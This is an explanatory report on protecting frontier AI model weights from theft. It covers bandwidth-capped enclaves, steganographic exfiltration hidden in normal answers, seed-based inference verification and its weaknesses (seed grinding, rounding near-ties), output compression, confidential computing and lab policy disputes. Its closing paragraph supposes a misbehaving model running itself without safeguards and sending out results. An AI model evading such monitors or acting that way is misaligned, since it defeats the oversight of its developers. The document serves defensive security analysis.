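RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarize them roughly as follows:

| Level | Whom the system can stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Probably amateurs |
| SL2 | Probably most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
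| SL3 | Probably cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Probably most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities |
| SL5 | Plausibly most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

The attackers considered at the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are mainly the cyber agencies of powerful states. The levels differ in how much effort such an agency makes, so defences that stop routine spying might fail once a government makes stealing a particular model its priority.

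Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for its stronger models come closest to SL3. They are meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the August report states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop those insiders and states.

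Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, partly because stricter customer checks and defences against copying a model through its answers make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. The company also runs its models in a growing number of data centres, some with better security than others.

### Weight enclaves

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from several AI companies. The standard's requirements should let laboratories reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. They are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

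The design isolates a research network from all outside networks and puts a second boundary around each weight enclave within it. The enclaves hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed.

Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave for the rest of the research network, so an attacker who takes over the enclave's software should not be able to raise the cap. The cap works even if nobody notices the attack, so it depends less on detection than most other controls in this field. It also works on encrypted data, because it counts bits without interpreting them.

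Suppose researchers need 10,000 tokens of about four bytes each per second from a model in an enclave. That takes 320 kilobits per second, and at this rate a thief would need 289 days to copy the trillion-weight model. Thiergart and colleagues state that such figures depend on the model being much larger than the outputs people need from it. If it isn't, the laboratory needs other controls.

They also suggest ways to keep outputs small. A laboratory can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It can remove the model's written reasoning from responses before they leave. It can also have the strongest model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models then carry out in the research network.

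The draft sets no numerical cap and lists the right threshold as an open question, which is understandable because the threshold depends on the model's size and how long an attacker is willing to wait. But until someone settles it, laboratories could claim to follow the standard whether their caps delay theft by a month or by ten years.

The design has two large drawbacks. First, training one model across several sites involves exchanging huge amounts of data, and under the draft most of it would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might synchronize once a day this way, but concede that such training may be infeasible. Second, the network has no connection to customers, so it suits a laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the main use they have in mind.

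### Weights hidden in normal answers

The assumption that outputs are small does not hold for a large public service. If a service sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it emits 32 megabits per second, or about 346 gigabytes a day. At that rate, its output matches the size of the trillion-weight model in 2.9 days. A cap low enough to prevent theft of the weights for months would therefore also block the service's normal output.

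A thief who controls the servers could send weights in place of answers, but customers would notice. A more careful thief would hide the weights in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. For example, where a sentence could continue with either "large" or "big", the choice can carry one hidden bit. Filters that look for strange text won't catch this, because both words are ordinary.

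Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose to detect it by checking whether the model would really have chosen each word. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one using random numbers. Computers derive these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. In one common method, the software picks the token t with the highest value of

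log p_t + g_t,

where p_t is the token's probability and g_t is a random number derived from the seed. The check then has four steps:

1. The service answers a question and records the seed.
2. A separate verification server gets the prompt, the answer and the seed.
3. It recomputes the scores for all the tokens in the answer. Because it already has the answer, it can process many tokens at once, which typically makes this 3 to 10 times faster than writing the answer.
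4. It flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have chosen with that seed.

Uncompromised servers can get slightly different results from the same calculation, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. Suppose a model scores "large" at 2.31 and "big" at 1.10 as the next word. Rounding couldn't make an uncompromised server send "big" instead of "large". If the scores were 2.3101 and 2.3100, rounding could explain either choice, so a thief could still hide one bit of data in the choice of word. Such near-ties are rare, which limits how much data a thief can send without being detected.

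Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. For the service with a million tokens a second, the time would rise from 2.9 days to about 580. By then the stolen model would probably be badly out of date.

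The paper gives a false alarm rate of below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, the example service would have up to 10,000 false alarms per second at the first rate, or 100 at the second. People couldn't review even 100 alarms per second one by one, so the software would have to look for servers with unusually many alarms.

For the method to work, the laboratory must also protect the verification server and the seed. The server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target for attack. A thief who controlled the seed could try about 1,000 seeds until an honest answer happened to encode the next ten bits, and that answer would pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where the model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, since the verification server would then compute the same answer.

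Cryptographic proofs could confirm that a server ran the right calculation without anyone repeating it. But for models the size of LLaMA-2, producing a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, so re-running the model is far more practical.

### Shorter answers, tighter limits

Laboratories can also compress a model's outputs, which lets them lower the cap on outgoing data without serving fewer people. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a large model's answers can be compressed if the receiver has a smaller model. A laboratory could keep the large model on the capped network and run the small one outside it to reconstruct each answer for the customer.

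Compression gives likely text short codes. A language model predicts likely text very well, so it compresses text much better than ordinary software does. The laboratory can also ask the large model for a shorter version of its answer before compressing it.

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The small model writes an answer, generates a yes-or-no question about it, and revises the answer using the large model's one-bit reply. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model's side can generate the same ones by running an identical copy of the small model.

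The table applies the paper's compression figures to the service with a million tokens a second. The last row assumes 600-token answers with ten replies each.

| What crosses the boundary | Size compared with the original | Rate needed | Time to steal one trillion bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 32 megabits/s | 2.9 days |
| Text compressed with ordinary software | About 33% | 11 megabits/s | 9 days |
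| Text compressed with a language model | About 10% | 3.2 megabits/s | 29 days |
| A shorter rewrite, then compressed | About 3% | 1 megabit/s | 96 days |
| Ten yes-or-no replies | About 0.05% | 17 kilobits/s | 15 years |

The 10% figure comes from text such as Wikipedia articles, which language models predict well. If nine tenths of natural text is predictable, a thief can hide data equal to about a tenth of an answer's size while keeping the answer natural-looking. Without any verification, stealing the weights through steganography at the example service would therefore take roughly a month, compared with 2.9 days for sending them openly.

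The last row is less promising than it looks, because most of the small model's improvement seems to come from checking its own work, which doesn't require any data to leave. Rinberg and colleagues report that ten replies from Claude Opus helped the smaller Claude Haiku solve 23–72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger model could solve, on five easier tests, and 7–38% on three harder ones. But Haiku solved almost as many when it answered its own questions. Averaged over the eight tests, Opus's replies added only about 2 percentage points, and on two tests Haiku did slightly better without them.

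Better questions would help. Haiku solved 52% of the programming problems when Opus also wrote the questions, instead of 38%. In practice the small model has to write them, so this mainly suggests that the method could work better as small models improve.

Compression also requires the sender and receiver to compute the same probabilities, so the rounding differences that complicate verification could garble a message. The laboratory has to run extra models for every answer as well. Even so, compressing answers with a language model looks like the most useful option for now, because it loses no information and allows the cap on outgoing data to be about ten times lower.

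### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to compute with them. At that point, someone who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during use as well. It typically works like this:

1. The laboratory sends encrypted weights to a machine in somebody else's data centre.
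2. The machine's chip measures the software that it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. This step is called attestation.
3. The laboratory's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved software.
4. If they match, the key server releases the decryption key to the protected part of the chip.
5. The chip decrypts the weights there and blocks the rest of the machine, including its administrator, from reading them.

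The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security. They ranked a related idea, a tamper-resistant hardware module that holds the weights, eighth.

Current AI chips offer only part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor for some of the isolation, and that commercial products exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. An attacker might also leak data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. New hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories that want them by 2028 have to ask chipmakers for them now.

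Confidential computing uses hardware to stop a data centre's administrator from reading the weights, but it does not stop approved software with a flaw from sending them out. Limiting the volume of outgoing data slows such a leak, though it would not prevent an administrator on site from reading the weights in memory.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers both. Appendix 4 of its safety and security chapter lists measures for protecting weights that a developer has not released, including:

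- a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- explicit authorization of the people and software that may access the weights, with a review at least every six months
- hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output
- confidential computing, where appropriate

The registry may be the most useful of these, since a laboratory can't limit the traffic around a copy it has lost track of. Six-monthly reviews are a weak requirement because they leave an unnecessary permission in place for another three months on average. Permissions under Anthropic's two-party rule expire automatically. The Code doesn't specify a maximum output rate, so a developer could satisfy that point with a limit that barely slows a thief.

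Developers choose whether to sign the Code, and signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Whether or not they sign, the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Departing from the Code is not an offence in itself, so a fine would require a breach of the Act.

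### Whether laboratories meet their own standards

In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was violating its own security policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights run in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just joined them as a host. The critic argued that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic considered such an attempt unlikely and did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, but objected that the policy promised more protection than the company provided.

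Much of the argument was about the meaning of "insider". On 14 May 2025, shortly before the new protections took effect, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy. According to Anthropic, the earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, that could include staff at a cloud company, although most readers would probably take "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic.

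Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions. The reply gave no details about particular partners. Another Anthropic employee first said that the critic's scenario was outside the policy's scope, but later explained that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorized access to the weights. On that reading, data-centre staff who can reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights are within the scope. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, but admitted not knowing all the details.

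Others pointed out that some cloud systems give the provider's staff no technical means of reading customers' data, and that independent testers have examined at least one such system. The critic answered that unlimited physical access usually defeats such protections. Designs that lock out administrators are a real obstacle, but vendors of commercial confidential computing don't promise that it will withstand physical attacks. The evidence that could settle the matter is in private contracts and audits. Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but outsiders can't check this.

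In February 2026, after the dispute had ended, Anthropic still used the disputed wording, defining sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". The company could settle the question of scope by stating whether its partners' staff count as insiders.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

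These scores measure what companies have written down, regardless of how good their security is or whether they follow their policies. The criteria also cover much more than weight security. The more relevant finding is that many policies are too vague to break, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Some commitments also became weaker over time without a clear explanation.

A California law, SB-53, lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own policies, although Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is unclear. Such a law gives companies a reason to follow their policies, but also to commit to less in them.

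Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it dropped the lists of required controls because it had found them too rigid, and it now publishes regular risk reports instead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for external review of the risk reports. Reviewers with access to the redacted caveats could judge the bandwidth limit far better than the public can.

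### What volume limits miss

A volume limit protects only large secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can send out a 10-megabyte folder with the design of a new training method in 80 seconds. A competitor with enough computers might prefer that folder to the weights, since it could help with every later model. Encryption keys are even smaller, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup needs only a 32-byte key.

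The limit doesn't apply to data that someone physically carries out, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The SL5 draft requires physical transport for large transfers between enclaves, which shifts part of the risk from the network to the couriers. The draft tries to contain that risk with encrypted drives, shielded racks, controlled entrances and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas.

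Authorized insiders are harder to stop, because laboratories have legitimate reasons to move weights. A company opening a new data centre can't wait 93 days for a model to arrive, so someone needs permission to use a faster route. That person, or a thief who takes over their account, could use the same route to steal the weights. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls among its remaining tasks. Requiring a second person to approve transfers helps against one dishonest employee, if the approver checks where the weights are going.

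Someone who controls the laboratory's own servers may not need to remove the weights. An intruder, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model could run the model on those servers, without the usual safeguards, and send out only the results. These might be a few pages of text, too little data for any practical limit to block.
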